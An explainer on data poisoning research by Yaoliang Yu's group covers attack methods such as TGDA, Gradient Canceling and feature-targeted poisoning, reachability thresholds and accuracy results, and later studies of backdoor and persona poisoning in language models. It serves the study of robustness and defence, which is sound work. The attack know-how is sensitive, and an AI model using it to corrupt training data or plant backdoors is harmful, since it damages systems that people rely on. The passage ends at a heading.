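# What Yaoliang Yu's poisoning and robustness findings imply for the reliability of trained AI systems

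## Data poisoning and Yu's research on it

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker does not alter the model directly, but puts bad examples into the dataset, which the developer then unknowingly uses for training. Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, dates the formal definition of such attacks to 2006 and the theory of learning from maliciously corrupted examples to 1988. The concern predates today's neural networks, but it has grown as developers have begun to gather their data from the open web.

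Yaoliang Yu is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo and has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at the Vector Institute in Toronto since 2019. Yu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) describes research on efficient and robust learning algorithms with formal guarantees, and Yu's publications cover optimisation, generative models and robust statistics. The poisoning papers are joint work, mainly with Gautam Kamath, a colleague at Waterloo and the Vector Institute, and Yiwei Lu, who wrote a doctoral thesis under Yu and Sun Sun and is now an assistant professor at the University of Ottawa. Lu is first author of the main papers and, according to the thesis, was primarily responsible for their core ideas, so "Yu's findings" is shorthand for a group's results.

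Yu has also taught poisoning and robustness to Waterloo's machine-learning students, and in July 2023 gave a talk titled "Data Poisoning: Hype or Real?" at a Vector Institute workshop. In the lecture notes *Robustness*, Yu (2025) presents robustness as a technical property, listing it beside accuracy, training time, privacy, fairness and interpretability as one measure of a classifier. Neither those notes nor the slides on poisoning include a general judgement on whether trained AI systems are safe to rely on, so the implications for reliability have to come from the papers.

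### How a classifier learns from examples

Most of the experiments concern image classifiers, programs that take a picture and output a label such as "dog" or "ship". In *Adversarial ML*, Yu (2019) breaks machine learning down into a model that makes predictions, a loss function that measures progress, a training algorithm and a set of example pairs. For an image classifier, each pair is a picture and its correct label. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and a modern network has millions of them. The loss is a single number that falls as the model gives the correct label a higher probability.

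Training usually starts from random weights. The computer calculates the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step the other way:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the average loss over the training examples, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. After many passes through the data, the weights settle near a point where the examples' gradients roughly cancel out. The main experiments in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) used 100 passes. Every example contributes its gradient to the average, and the algorithm cannot distinguish examples from honest sources from poisoned ones. A poisoned picture therefore affects the weights just as a clean one does, and enough poisoned pictures can shift the point where the weights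 settle.

The developer cares about test accuracy, the share of unseen examples that the model labels correctly. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. When Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on the clean data, it reached 94.95% test accuracy. They measure an attack by the accuracy drop, which is how many percentage points test accuracy falls from this baseline when a model is trained from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together.

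### How strangers get into the training set

Outsiders have little opportunity to poison a dataset if the developer takes and labels every picture in-house, but web-scale datasets are more exposed. LAION-5B, which developers have used to train image generators, contains links to more than five billion captioned images rather than the images themselves. Anyone who downloads the images gets whatever is at those addresses that day. If a web domain's registration lapses, someone else can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

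Lu drew eight random samples of 50,000 images each from the dataset and found that about a third of the links had expired. That figure probably overstates the share an attacker could seize, since a site may have taken a picture down without its domain being for sale. But Lu cites a finding by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues that 60 US dollars would buy control of about 40,000 samples.

An attacker can also send corrupted samples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data, a malicious participant already has access to the training process. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that the volume and variety of the data make it impractical for developers to inspect every sample.

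### What the attacker wants

An indiscriminate attack is poisoning meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. For example, someone might feed a spam filter messages that make it worse at sorting all mail, until its users switch it off. A targeted attack makes the model err on particular chosen inputs, so that it might label one specific photograph of a dog "fish" but still label other dogs correctly. In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small yellow square in the corner of a picture, and otherwise works normally. A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and later to the input at the moment of use, to add the trigger.

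These attacks differ in how easily a developer would notice them. A successful indiscriminate attack lowers test accuracy, and a developer with a clean baseline can see the drop. A backdoor can leave test accuracy almost unchanged, because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger. Most of Yu's poisoning results concern indiscriminate attacks on image classifiers, so any evidence that these attacks do little harm does not extend to backdoors.

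The group has also studied targeted poisoning of image generators. Lu describes training pictures that look nothing like a given copyrighted image but lead a generator trained on them to reproduce it. One demonstration used Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* as the copyrighted image.

### Adding examples and altering them

Lu and colleagues concentrate on attackers who add poisoned examples but leave the developer's clean images unchanged. They regard altering the clean images as less realistic, because an attacker would have to break into the developer's database.

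Altering images makes more sense when the person doing it owns them. A photographer might add faint noise to every image before posting it, so that a model trained on scraped copies learns nothing useful. Researchers call such images unlearnable examples. One method, error-minimising noise, adds noise that correlates with the label, so the network learns the noise instead of the image content. Lu and colleagues tested this method by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varying the share of training images that carried the noise.

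| Share of training images altered | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% |
| 40% | 93.10% |
| 60% | 91.90% |
| 80% | 86.85% |
| 100% | 19.93% |

Nearly all the loss in accuracy comes when the last fifth of the clean images is replaced. With one image in five left clean, the network still labels 86.85% of the test images correctly. With none left clean, its accuracy is not far above the 10% that guessing would give. An attacker who can only add pictures can't cause that final drop, because the clean images remain. When Lu and colleagues added noise-bearing images equal to 3% of the clean set, without replacing any, accuracy fell by 0.19 points. The figures for unlearnable examples are therefore a poor guide to what a stranger can do by posting pictures on the web. They may also be a poor guide for photographers, as Lu and colleagues quote critics who say the approach gives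 "a false sense of security".

### Adversarial examples are a different problem

Poisoning happens before or during training. An adversarial example is a small change to an input after training, when the model's weights are fixed. Yu defines it as a small Δx for which f(x + Δx) ≠ f(x), where f is the trained classifier and x is an input such as a photograph. Indiscriminate poisoning instead changes the weights and leaves the test photographs unaltered.

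Yu tells students that adversarial examples exist for any classifier that does not give every input the same label. Such a classifier must have a boundary between labels, and a small change will flip the label of an input close enough to that boundary. Yu says the existence of adversarial examples "is not surprising", but their ubiquity is. An adversarial example works only if the attacker can tamper with the input at the moment of use, whereas a data poisoner can post some pictures, do nothing further, and affect people the poisoner will never encounter.

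### Measuring the amount of poison

The poisoning ratio, ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Yu (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, gives the example of 300 poisoned examples added to 10,000 clean ones, which makes ε = 3%. The poisoned share of the whole mixture is slightly smaller. With N clean examples there are εN poisoned ones and (1 + ε)N in total, so the share is

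λ = ε / (1 + ε)

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Lu and colleagues set aside 30% of the 50,000 training images for validation, which left 35,000. At ε = 3%, the attacker adds 0.03 × 35,000 = 1,050 poisoned images, which make up 2.9% of the resulting 36,050.

At small values ε and λ are nearly equal, but they diverge quickly. At ε = 1 the attacker has added as many images as the developer had, so half of the mixture is poisoned. At ε = 4 the poisoned share is 80%. ε has no upper limit, while λ reaches 1 only when no clean data remains. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) therefore treat unlearnable examples as the special case λ = 1.

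Yu's robustness lecture also covers Peter Huber's contamination model, in which a share ε of the data comes from an arbitrary bad source and the rest from the true one. Huber's ε corresponds to λ here, not to the poisoning ratio.

Lu and colleagues chose a default poisoning ratio of 3% in 2022 to represent an attacker with limited access to the data. Whether 3% is small depends on the dataset. In a specialised collection of 10,000 images it means 300 pictures, which one person could plant. In LAION-5B it would mean more than 150 million, while the 40,000 samples that $60 would buy make up less than a thousandth of one per cent. The 2023 paper proves that common classifiers can have a reachability threshold, a poisoning ratio ε below which no poisoned data can make a given set of damaged weights a resting point of training. The proofs for certified defences instead hold up to a stated number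 of poisoned examples, rather than a ratio.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has only the training data can do little more than flip labels, which Lu and colleagues found very weak against neural networks. An attacker with what they call training-only knowledge also knows the model's design and training procedure, and can simulate the developer's training run and tailor the poisoned data to it. An attacker with perfect knowledge also has the test data used to evaluate the model. Lu and colleagues assume training-only knowledge because developers often keep test data private, and they let the attacker use the validation images as a substitute.

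Yu's two main attacks depend on this kind of knowledge. Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA) accounts for how the developer will retrain the model. Gradient Canceling (GC) steers training towards damaged weights that the attacker has picked in advance, which requires the gradient of the clean data.

In slides on poisoning, Yu concedes that a fully informed attacker is "not realistic". The assumption is still useful for estimating the worst case. If a well-informed attacker does little harm, an ignorant one using the same method will probably do less. But a successful attack under these conditions does not establish that a stranger on the web could repeat it.

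An attacker who doesn't know the developer's exact model may still be able to poison it effectively by building the poison against a surrogate, a model that stands in for the developer's. Lu and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 3%, and found that the surrogate had to be well chosen but did not have to match the target. Poison built against the target itself, a plain three-layer network, lowered its accuracy by 1.50 points. Poison built against a convolutional network, which has a different design, lowered the target's accuracy by 1.47 points, but poison built against logistic regression, a much simpler model, lowered it by only 0.12.

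### Clean-label poisoning

The crudest way to poison data is to mislabel it, for example by marking a picture of a cat "truck", and a person who checks the data can catch this. Clean-label poisoning alters the picture but keeps the correct label. TGDA is a clean-label attack. It uses the labels when generating poisoned pictures but never changes them, so someone who checks only for mislabelled images would find nothing wrong.

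The term "clean-label" describes only the labels, so the images themselves can still look altered. In the MNIST experiments, the poisoned digits built against neural networks looked very similar to the originals, but those built against logistic regression were visibly different, even though their labels were correct. In later work on pre-trained networks, Lu found that Gradient Canceling produced images with no recognisable content unless the attacker explicitly limited how far the images could change. A curator who looked at these unrecognisable images as well as their labels would presumably discard them.

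## How much accuracy poisoned data has cost

Before 2022, indiscriminate attacks worked well on simple classifiers such as logistic regression but did little to neural networks. That year Lu and colleagues built a stronger attack, TGDA, and tested it under conditions closer to ordinary training. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, TGDA lowered the accuracy of a small classifier of handwritten digits by about one percentage point, while a later attack by the group lowered that of a medical image classifier by 49 points. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how much the poisoned images could differ from real ones.

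### Poisoning as a game

Lu and colleagues treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poisoned images. The developer follows by training a classifier on the whole dataset, clean and poisoned alike. The attacker's problem is to find images for which even a fully trained classifier is a bad one:

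choose P to maximise L(V, w\*), where w\* minimises L(C ∪ P, w)

Here C is the clean training set, P is the set of poisoned images, V is a set of clean validation images, and w\* is the weights that training produces. The developer wants a low loss on C and P combined, while the attacker wants a high loss on clean images the classifier has not seen.

A poisoned image's effect on the validation loss is hard to estimate because it occurs only through retraining. Changing a pixel alters the training loss, which shifts the weights where training settles, and this changes the validation loss. TGDA estimates the combined effect of these changes, which is the "total gradient" in its name. It repeatedly adjusts the poisoned images to raise the validation loss, training a simulated copy of the developer's classifier between adjustments.

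On MNIST, nearly all of the damage depended on simulating the retraining. The poison lowered a three-layer network's accuracy by 0.02 points when the simulated classifier stayed fixed, and by 1.50 points when it retrained as the attack went on. Having the developer move first reduced the drop for a small convolutional network from 1.11 points to 0.47. Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler game in which the attacker only tries to raise the developer's training loss, and the convolutional network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points.

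### What TGDA cost in 2022

Earlier researchers often tested attacks on only part of a dataset, such as 1,000 MNIST images or two classes out of ten. Lu and colleagues used all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the full training sets, except for the share they held back for validation. They also used the same training settings for the clean baseline and the poisoned run, because a classifier that stops training early can score badly even without poison.

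These are the accuracy drops at ε = 3%, in percentage points:

| Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

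Flipped labels barely lowered the neural networks' accuracy. Even at ε = 100%, the two MNIST networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points. In *Publications*, Lu summarizes the 2022 paper as finding that neural networks are "surprisingly hard" to poison indiscriminately.

Because ResNet-18 made few mistakes to begin with, a 5.54-point drop in accuracy more than doubled its errors on the 10,000 test images, from 505 to 1,059. The MNIST convolutional network's errors also more than doubled, from 87 to 198. Anyone who relies on a classifier because it is very accurate would care about such an increase, even though the classifier still labels most images correctly.

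Lu and colleagues had hoped for an accuracy drop far larger than ε, as can happen in simpler statistical problems, but TGDA's damage grew only modestly as they added poison. Poisoning ResNet-18 also took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, and they listed deeper networks and larger datasets as a limitation. These computational limits reflect the methods and hardware of 2022, so they give little assurance about what an attacker could do now.

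### Gradient Canceling

The modest results could mean either that the attacks were poor or that retraining on mostly clean data gives a classifier some real protection. To investigate, Lu and colleagues in 2023 compared TGDA with parameter corruption, in which the attacker overwrites the model's weights directly and needs no poisoned data. TGDA had changed the three-layer network's weights by 55% in relative terms and lowered its accuracy by 1.50 points, while parameter corruption changed them by 50% and lowered accuracy by 20.03 points. Far worse models therefore existed at a similar distance from the clean one, but TGDA was not reaching them.

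Gradient Canceling begins with one of these damaged models and works backwards to the data. At the damaged weights, the gradients of the clean examples do not cancel out, so training on clean data alone would move the weights away. The attack searches for poisoned images whose gradients offset the clean ones at exactly that point:

g(C) + ε g(P) ≈ 0

In this formula, g(C) and g(P) are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples at the damaged weights. Because ε multiplies the second term, a small amount of poison needs large gradients to balance the clean gradient. If ε is below a damaged model's reachability threshold τ, no poison can balance it.

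Even a perfect balance shows only that training would stay at the damaged weights if it got there. It doesn't guarantee that a run from random weights will arrive at them. Lu and colleagues therefore retrained every classifier from scratch to measure the damage. They also added ResNet-34, a deeper network, and TinyImageNet, a dataset with 100,000 training images. The accuracy drops, in percentage points, were:

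| Dataset and classifier | TGDA, ε = 3% | Gradient Canceling, ε = 3% | Gradient Canceling, ε = 10% | Gradient Canceling, ε = 100% | Damaged model it aimed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three-layer network | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 20.03 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 24.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 21.69 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 24.77 |

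At ε = 3%, Gradient Canceling lowered every network's accuracy by at least twice as much as TGDA did, so the small losses measured earlier were partly due to a weak attack. The first few per cent of poison also caused most of the accuracy loss in the larger networks. Raising ε from 3% to 100% requires about 33 times as many poisoned images, but it increased ResNet-18's accuracy drop only from 13.73 points to 18.33.

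Breaking into the developer's database to replace clean images would have helped the attacker little. When Lu and colleagues replaced randomly chosen clean MNIST images with poisoned ones, the convolutional network's accuracy fell by 9.62 points, compared with 9.55 when they only added poisoned images. They note that an attacker who removed the most useful clean images might do more damage.

### Poison that stays within the range of real images

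Gradient Canceling can produce poisoned images with pixel values outside the range found in the clean data. When Lu and colleagues confined the MNIST poison to the range of the clean training set, the accuracy loss at ε = 3% shrank from 9.55 points to 5.87 for the convolutional network and from 6.10 to 3.25 for the three-layer network.

The paper gives no range-limited figures for CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet. The drops of 13.22 and 13.73 points appear in the same set of results as the 9.55-point drop for MNIST, which was measured without the limit, so they were almost certainly measured without it too. How large they would be with the limit is unknown.

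The range-limited figures are the relevant ones for someone who posts pictures online and waits for a developer to collect them. An ordinary image file stores each pixel's brightness between a fixed minimum and maximum, so nobody can post a picture with a pixel brighter than white. Out-of-range poison could work only if it reached the training set as raw numbers and nobody checked them.

### When only the last layer is trained

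Many developers train only part of a network for each task instead of the whole thing. They take a feature extractor, a network that has already learned to turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe it, and train only a final layer that converts features into labels. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attacker could still do damage if the extractor was trustworthy and frozen, so that poison could affect only the final layer.

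They tested two situations, both with CIFAR-10 as the labelled data. In one, the extractor had already learned from the same CIFAR-10 images without their labels, and clean accuracy was 89.71%. In the other, it had learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection, so CIFAR-10 was new to it. Clean accuracy there was 93.03%. At ε = 3% the attacker added 1,500 images to the 50,000 clean ones, with these drops in percentage points:

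| Attack | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling, no limits on the images | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient Canceling, images in range and similar to real ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Feature-targeted attack | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature-targeted attack, abnormal images removed | not reported | 7.21 |

The poisoned images that lowered accuracy by 29.54 and 39.35 points were meaningless noise. Their pixel values were about 100 times larger than normal for the same dataset and 290 times larger for the new one. When the images had to keep their pixel values in the normal range and resemble real images, the accuracy loss shrank by roughly nine-tenths. Lu and colleagues concluded that Gradient Canceling "may not be considered a strong threat" under those limits.

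Lu and colleagues then designed the feature-targeted attack to get around the limits. It picks a damaged last layer, works out which features would keep the layer in that state during training, and searches for realistic images that the extractor converts into roughly those features. The image search limits the attack. Inserting the harmful features directly would lower accuracy by 36.61 points on the same dataset and 43.02 on the new one, but the researchers could not find normal-looking images that fully reproduced those features.

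On the new dataset, too, about an eighth of the poisoned images accounted for two-thirds of the 21.53-point drop. Of the 1,500 poisoned images, 181 had abnormally large pixel values, and removing them reduced the drop to 7.21 points. Allowing more visible noise raised the initial drop to 33.45 points, but removing the abnormal images reduced it to 6.65.

The attack had similar effects with other extractors and tasks. With the abnormal images removed, it lowered accuracy by 6.33 points with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and by 7.05 with CLIP, an extractor that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text. On CIFAR-100, a task with 100 classes, it lowered accuracy by 6.69 points.

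The exception was PatchCamelyon, a dataset of microscope images for detecting cancer in lymph-node tissue. The experiment used 5,000 training images and at most 150 poisoned ones. Gradient Canceling without limits on the images lowered accuracy by 49.05 points. The feature-targeted attack, again with abnormal images removed, lowered it by 15.33 points, from 79.12% to 63.79%. Guessing would be right about half the time, since the task is yes-or-no. Lu and colleagues suggest that a task very different from the extractor's original training may be more fragile. This is probably the study's most worrying result for reliability, because small specialised datasets are common in medicine and an attacker would need to plant only 150 images.

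Freezing the extractor did help against one kind of poisoning, the error-minimising noise used in unlearnable examples. When added to every CIFAR-10 training image, this noise lowered accuracy by 74.84 points for a network trained from random weights and by 7.55 points with the frozen extractor that had learned from CIFAR-10.

### What attackers outside the laboratory would lack

In all these experiments, the attacker knew the clean training data, the model's design and the training procedure. In the 2024 study, the attacker also had the extractor's weights, which is plausible when the extractor is public. Knowing the developer's own data is a much bigger assumption, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that such attacks "may not always be realistic".

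The 2022 experiments with surrogate models relax only part of this assumption, because the attacker still had the full training data. Across the MNIST classifiers that Lu and colleagues paired, accuracy fell by between 0.12 and 3.22 points. Poison built against the convolutional network was effective against all three classifiers, and it reduced logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, compared with 2.79 for poison designed for logistic regression. Poison built against logistic regression reduced the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Guessing the wrong model may therefore make an attack almost ineffective, or may not weaken it at all. These results come from three small classifiers of handwritten digits, so they are weak evidence about larger models, and the 2023 paper has no equivalent test of Gradient Canceling. That attack is designed to produce particular weights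 in a particular network, so it may well transfer less easily.

The size of the training set also seems to matter. Lu and colleagues ran two older attacks on the task of telling 1s from 7s, keeping ε at 3% while the training set grew. Both attacks became weaker, even though the number of poisoned images rose in proportion to the clean ones. One of them, the back-gradient attack, had looked effective in earlier work with 1,000 training images. On the full MNIST data, it lowered accuracy by 0.37 points for the three-layer network and 0.09 for the convolutional network. Results from small samples can therefore overstate the danger to a model trained on much more data. But Lu and colleagues did not repeat this test with TGDA, and a better attack might not weaken as the training set grows.

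Many deployed systems also differ from laboratory ones because developers quantize them, storing the finished model's weights at lower precision to save memory. A 2024 workshop paper listed by Lu found that quantization made networks more robust to several poisoning attacks.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) developed a way to calculate how a change to the training data affects the final model, by tracing the effect back through the entire training run. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while Gradient Canceling, the best attack of 2023, reduced it only to 91% in the same comparison.

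Gradient Canceling, the 2023 attack, lowered accuracy by 13.73 points in the Waterloo group's experiments but by only about one point in another team's, so the original figure is a poor prediction for a new system. The gap may partly reflect differences between the classifiers, since the two teams' clean accuracies differ. A better method then lowered accuracy by 14 points where Gradient Canceling had nearly failed, so a developer who had tested a classifier only against the 2023 attack and seen almost no damage would have been wrong to call it safe.

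However, the 14-point figure may overstate what an outside attacker could achieve. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often produce gradients that are useless for designing such an attack. Their general method includes redesigning the routine to make the gradients usable, which an outsider cannot do because the developer controls the training.

Some recent research on lowering accuracy still uses very small tests. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports accuracy losses that persisted after five passes through the data in poisoning experiments on MNIST, whereas Lu and colleagues used 100 passes in 2022. Experiments on large language models have focused on narrower changes in behaviour, and larger models have been little safer than smaller ones. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), data poisoned to sway a model towards a chosen public figure worked for more of the 30 figures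 in a model with 27 billion weights than in versions with 4 and 12 billion.

Backdoor attacks contrast most clearly with the MNIST result on training-set size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

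*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, says the 2025 International AI Safety Report highlighted this result as undermining the intuition that larger datasets dilute poison. The evidence supports that reading for backdoors. The survey makes a broader claim, that the effectiveness of poisoning in general depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could make a model worse at ordinary tasks, and their attacker wanted the model's normal behaviour to stay intact.

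A plausible reason the two kinds of attack scale differently is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the model's response to the trigger. An indiscriminate attack has to change how the model handles ordinary inputs, and every additional clean example trains the model against that change.

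## How much poisoned data an attacker needs

The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants the trained model to do. The reachability threshold that Lu and colleagues derived in 2023 can require more poisoned data than clean data. But each threshold applies to one exact set of weights, and attacks have done serious damage at much lower ratios of poisoned to clean data. For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned examples matters more than the ratio.

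### When a damaged model is reachable

Suppose an attacker has chosen target parameters w, the weights of a damaged model. Lu and colleagues call w reachable if some poisoned data makes the average gradient at w exactly zero on the mixture of clean and poisoned examples:

g(C) + ε g(P) = 0

Gradient Canceling searches for this balance between clean and poisoned gradients. The definition does not specify how hard the poisoned data is to find.

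A larger ratio never makes w harder to reach for an attacker who is free to choose the data. Suppose 100 poisoned examples make w reachable against 1,000 clean ones. An attacker who can add 210 examples could add 110 poisoned ones of the same kind and 100 that match the distribution of the clean data. The training set then effectively has 1,100 clean examples and 110 poisoned ones, the same ten-to-one mixture, so the average gradient at w is still zero.

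### Why classifiers have a threshold

Whether a tiny ratio is enough depends on the loss function. Least-squares regression predicts a number, such as a house price, and its loss is half the squared error. With one input x, an answer y and a single weight w, an example's gradient is (wx − y)x, which the attacker can make as large as they like by choosing an extreme y. To cancel an average clean gradient g, the attacker can place every poisoned example at x = 1 with y = w + g/ε, where ε is the ratio. Any ratio above zero works, but smaller ratios require more extreme values of y. When Lu and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling on a small synthetic regression problem, it produced the target at every ratio tested, and the poisoned points lay farther from the clean data when there were fewer of them.

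Logistic regression, which chooses between two labels, behaves differently. If the labels are +1 and −1, multiplying each input by its label gives a single quantity x that contains both. The model labels an example correctly when w·x is positive. The loss is log(1 + e^(−w·x)), and its gradient is

−x / (1 + e^(w·x))

Let g be the average clean gradient at the damaged weights. The inner product ⟨w, g⟩ is positive when training on the clean data would shrink those weights, so the poisoned examples have to push them outwards again. If t stands for w·x, one poisoned example pushes outwards by t / (1 + e^t). Moving the example farther out raises the top of this fraction, but the bottom grows exponentially, because training barely adjusts to an example that the model already labels correctly and confidently. The push peaks at about 0.2785, when t is about 1.28. No poisoned example can do better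 than that, so the attacker needs enough of them to match the clean data:

τ = max{⟨w, g⟩ / 0.2785, 0}

Below this reachability threshold, no poisoned data can produce w, but at or above it some can if the attacker may use any input. Support vector machines and AdaBoost, two other standard classifiers, have thresholds for the same reason.

With more than two classes, a larger constant replaces 0.2785, about 1.10 for ten classes. The condition is then necessary but not sufficient, so w is unreachable below τ and may also be unreachable above it. Exact reachability requires every entry in a table of gradients to cancel, but the formula tests only one sum taken from that table. In a neural network, the formula also covers only the last layer.

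### A worked example

An invented example, not from the paper, shows how much τ can vary between equally inaccurate models. Each model has one input, and multiplying that input by the label gives +2 for every clean data point. Any positive weight therefore labels all the clean data correctly, and any negative weight labels all of it wrongly.

Suppose the attacker wants w = −1. The clean gradient there is −2 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about −1.76, so ⟨w, g⟩ is 1.76 and τ is about 6.33. The attacker would need 6,330 poisoned examples for every 1,000 clean ones.

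The weight w = −0.01 is as inaccurate as w = −1 but much less confident, giving the correct label a probability of 49.5% instead of 12%. Its clean gradient is about −1.01, so ⟨w, g⟩ is 0.0101 and τ is about 0.036, or 36 poisoned examples per 1,000 clean ones. But for t to reach 1.28, each poisoned example must be near −128, which is 64 times as far from zero as the clean data.

If the developer rejects any input outside the range from −2 to +2, the most useful poisoned example is at −2, where its gradient is 2 / (1 + e^0.02), or about 0.99. Cancelling the clean gradient then takes a ratio of poisoned to clean data of 1.01 / 0.99, which is e^0.02 or about 1.02. This simple range check raises the amount of poisoned data needed to produce this model 28-fold, to more than the amount of clean data. Every other negative weight also requires more poisoned data than clean data.

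Real data is rarely this tidy, but Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that linear classifiers can resist indiscriminate attacks without any other defence if the classes are far apart, each class varies little and the attacker is limited to a small range of inputs.

Lu and colleagues also found that less confident targets are easier to reach. They halved the weights of a damaged logistic regression model for MNIST, which left its predicted labels unchanged. Its τ fell from 1.15 to 0.54, and retraining at ε = 3% lowered accuracy by 44.11 points instead of 22.97.

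### Testing the threshold

The clearest test used a toy dataset based on the logical OR function, with four points in a plane, each repeated 50 times with slight noise. Logistic regression trained on the clean data labelled every point correctly. Lu and colleagues then chose a grid of target models that labelled every point wrongly, calculated the threshold τ for each, and ran Gradient Canceling at different poisoning ratios ε. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only once ε reached τ. They saw a similar pattern on a ten-input synthetic dataset and on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, though the drop in accuracy matched τ less closely as the number of inputs grew. They attribute this mostly to Gradient Canceling converging less easily with more inputs.

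For larger models, they reported τ using the two-class formula because it predicted their results better. The bound that the theorem supports is about four times smaller for ten classes and 11 times smaller for TinyImageNet's 200. The last two columns show how much of the target model's accuracy drop the attack achieved after retraining:

| Dataset and classifier | τ, two-class formula | τ, correct number of classes | Share of target's drop at ε = 3% | Share at ε = two-class τ |
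|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 1.15 | 0.29 | 32% | 98% |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 2.48 | 0.63 | 30% | 95% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.98 | 0.25 | 39% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 63% | 92% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 53% | 92% |

The two-class figure is a fair guide to when an attack will achieve nearly all of the target's damage, but it isn't a true minimum. In one experiment, the two-class formula gave a τ of 2.33 for a target logistic regression model that TGDA had already produced at ε = 1.

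### Why τ is not a safety line

A poisoning ratio of 0.03 lowered accuracy by 13.73 points, nearly two-thirds of the 21.69 points that the damaged ResNet-18 had lost. That model's τ was 1.29, so a developer might wrongly conclude that an attacker would need more poison than clean data to do that kind of harm. Even the ten-class bound of 0.33 is about 11 times the ratio that caused the 13.73-point loss.

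This does not contradict the theorem, which rules out only the exact target model when there is too little poison. Training may still produce a different model that is almost as bad. Earlier work on simpler models had suggested this. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, proved a minimum number of poisoned points for reaching a target model exactly, but also designed an attack that gets steadily closer to it. The remaining distance shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so halving the distance takes four times as many points.

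The safe limit on the poisoning ratio would be the lowest τ among all models that do unacceptable damage. For logistic regression with unrestricted inputs, that limit is zero, because shrinking the weights pushes τ towards zero without changing the model's predicted labels. In the worked example, w = −0.001 would need a ratio of only 0.0036, with poisoned points near −1,280. So the theorem gives no safe ratio for such a classifier unless something limits the inputs.

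In practice, τ may be more useful to attackers than to defenders. Lu and colleagues describe how attackers could use it to choose a target. They would prepare models damaged to varying degrees, discard those whose τ is above the poisoning ratio available to them, and run Gradient Canceling on the rest. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that many attacks have no target parameters.

There is evidence that general damage to language models builds up gradually. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on text with varying amounts of random poison and measured the relative rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts clean text less well. The rise followed an approximate power law, C × (poisoned share)^a. They proved that a would be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage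 to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so a curve fitted to one model may not predict the damage to another. But this kind of damage clearly depends on the poisoned share, and the curve has no threshold below which the damage is zero.

### Backdoors depend more on the number of examples

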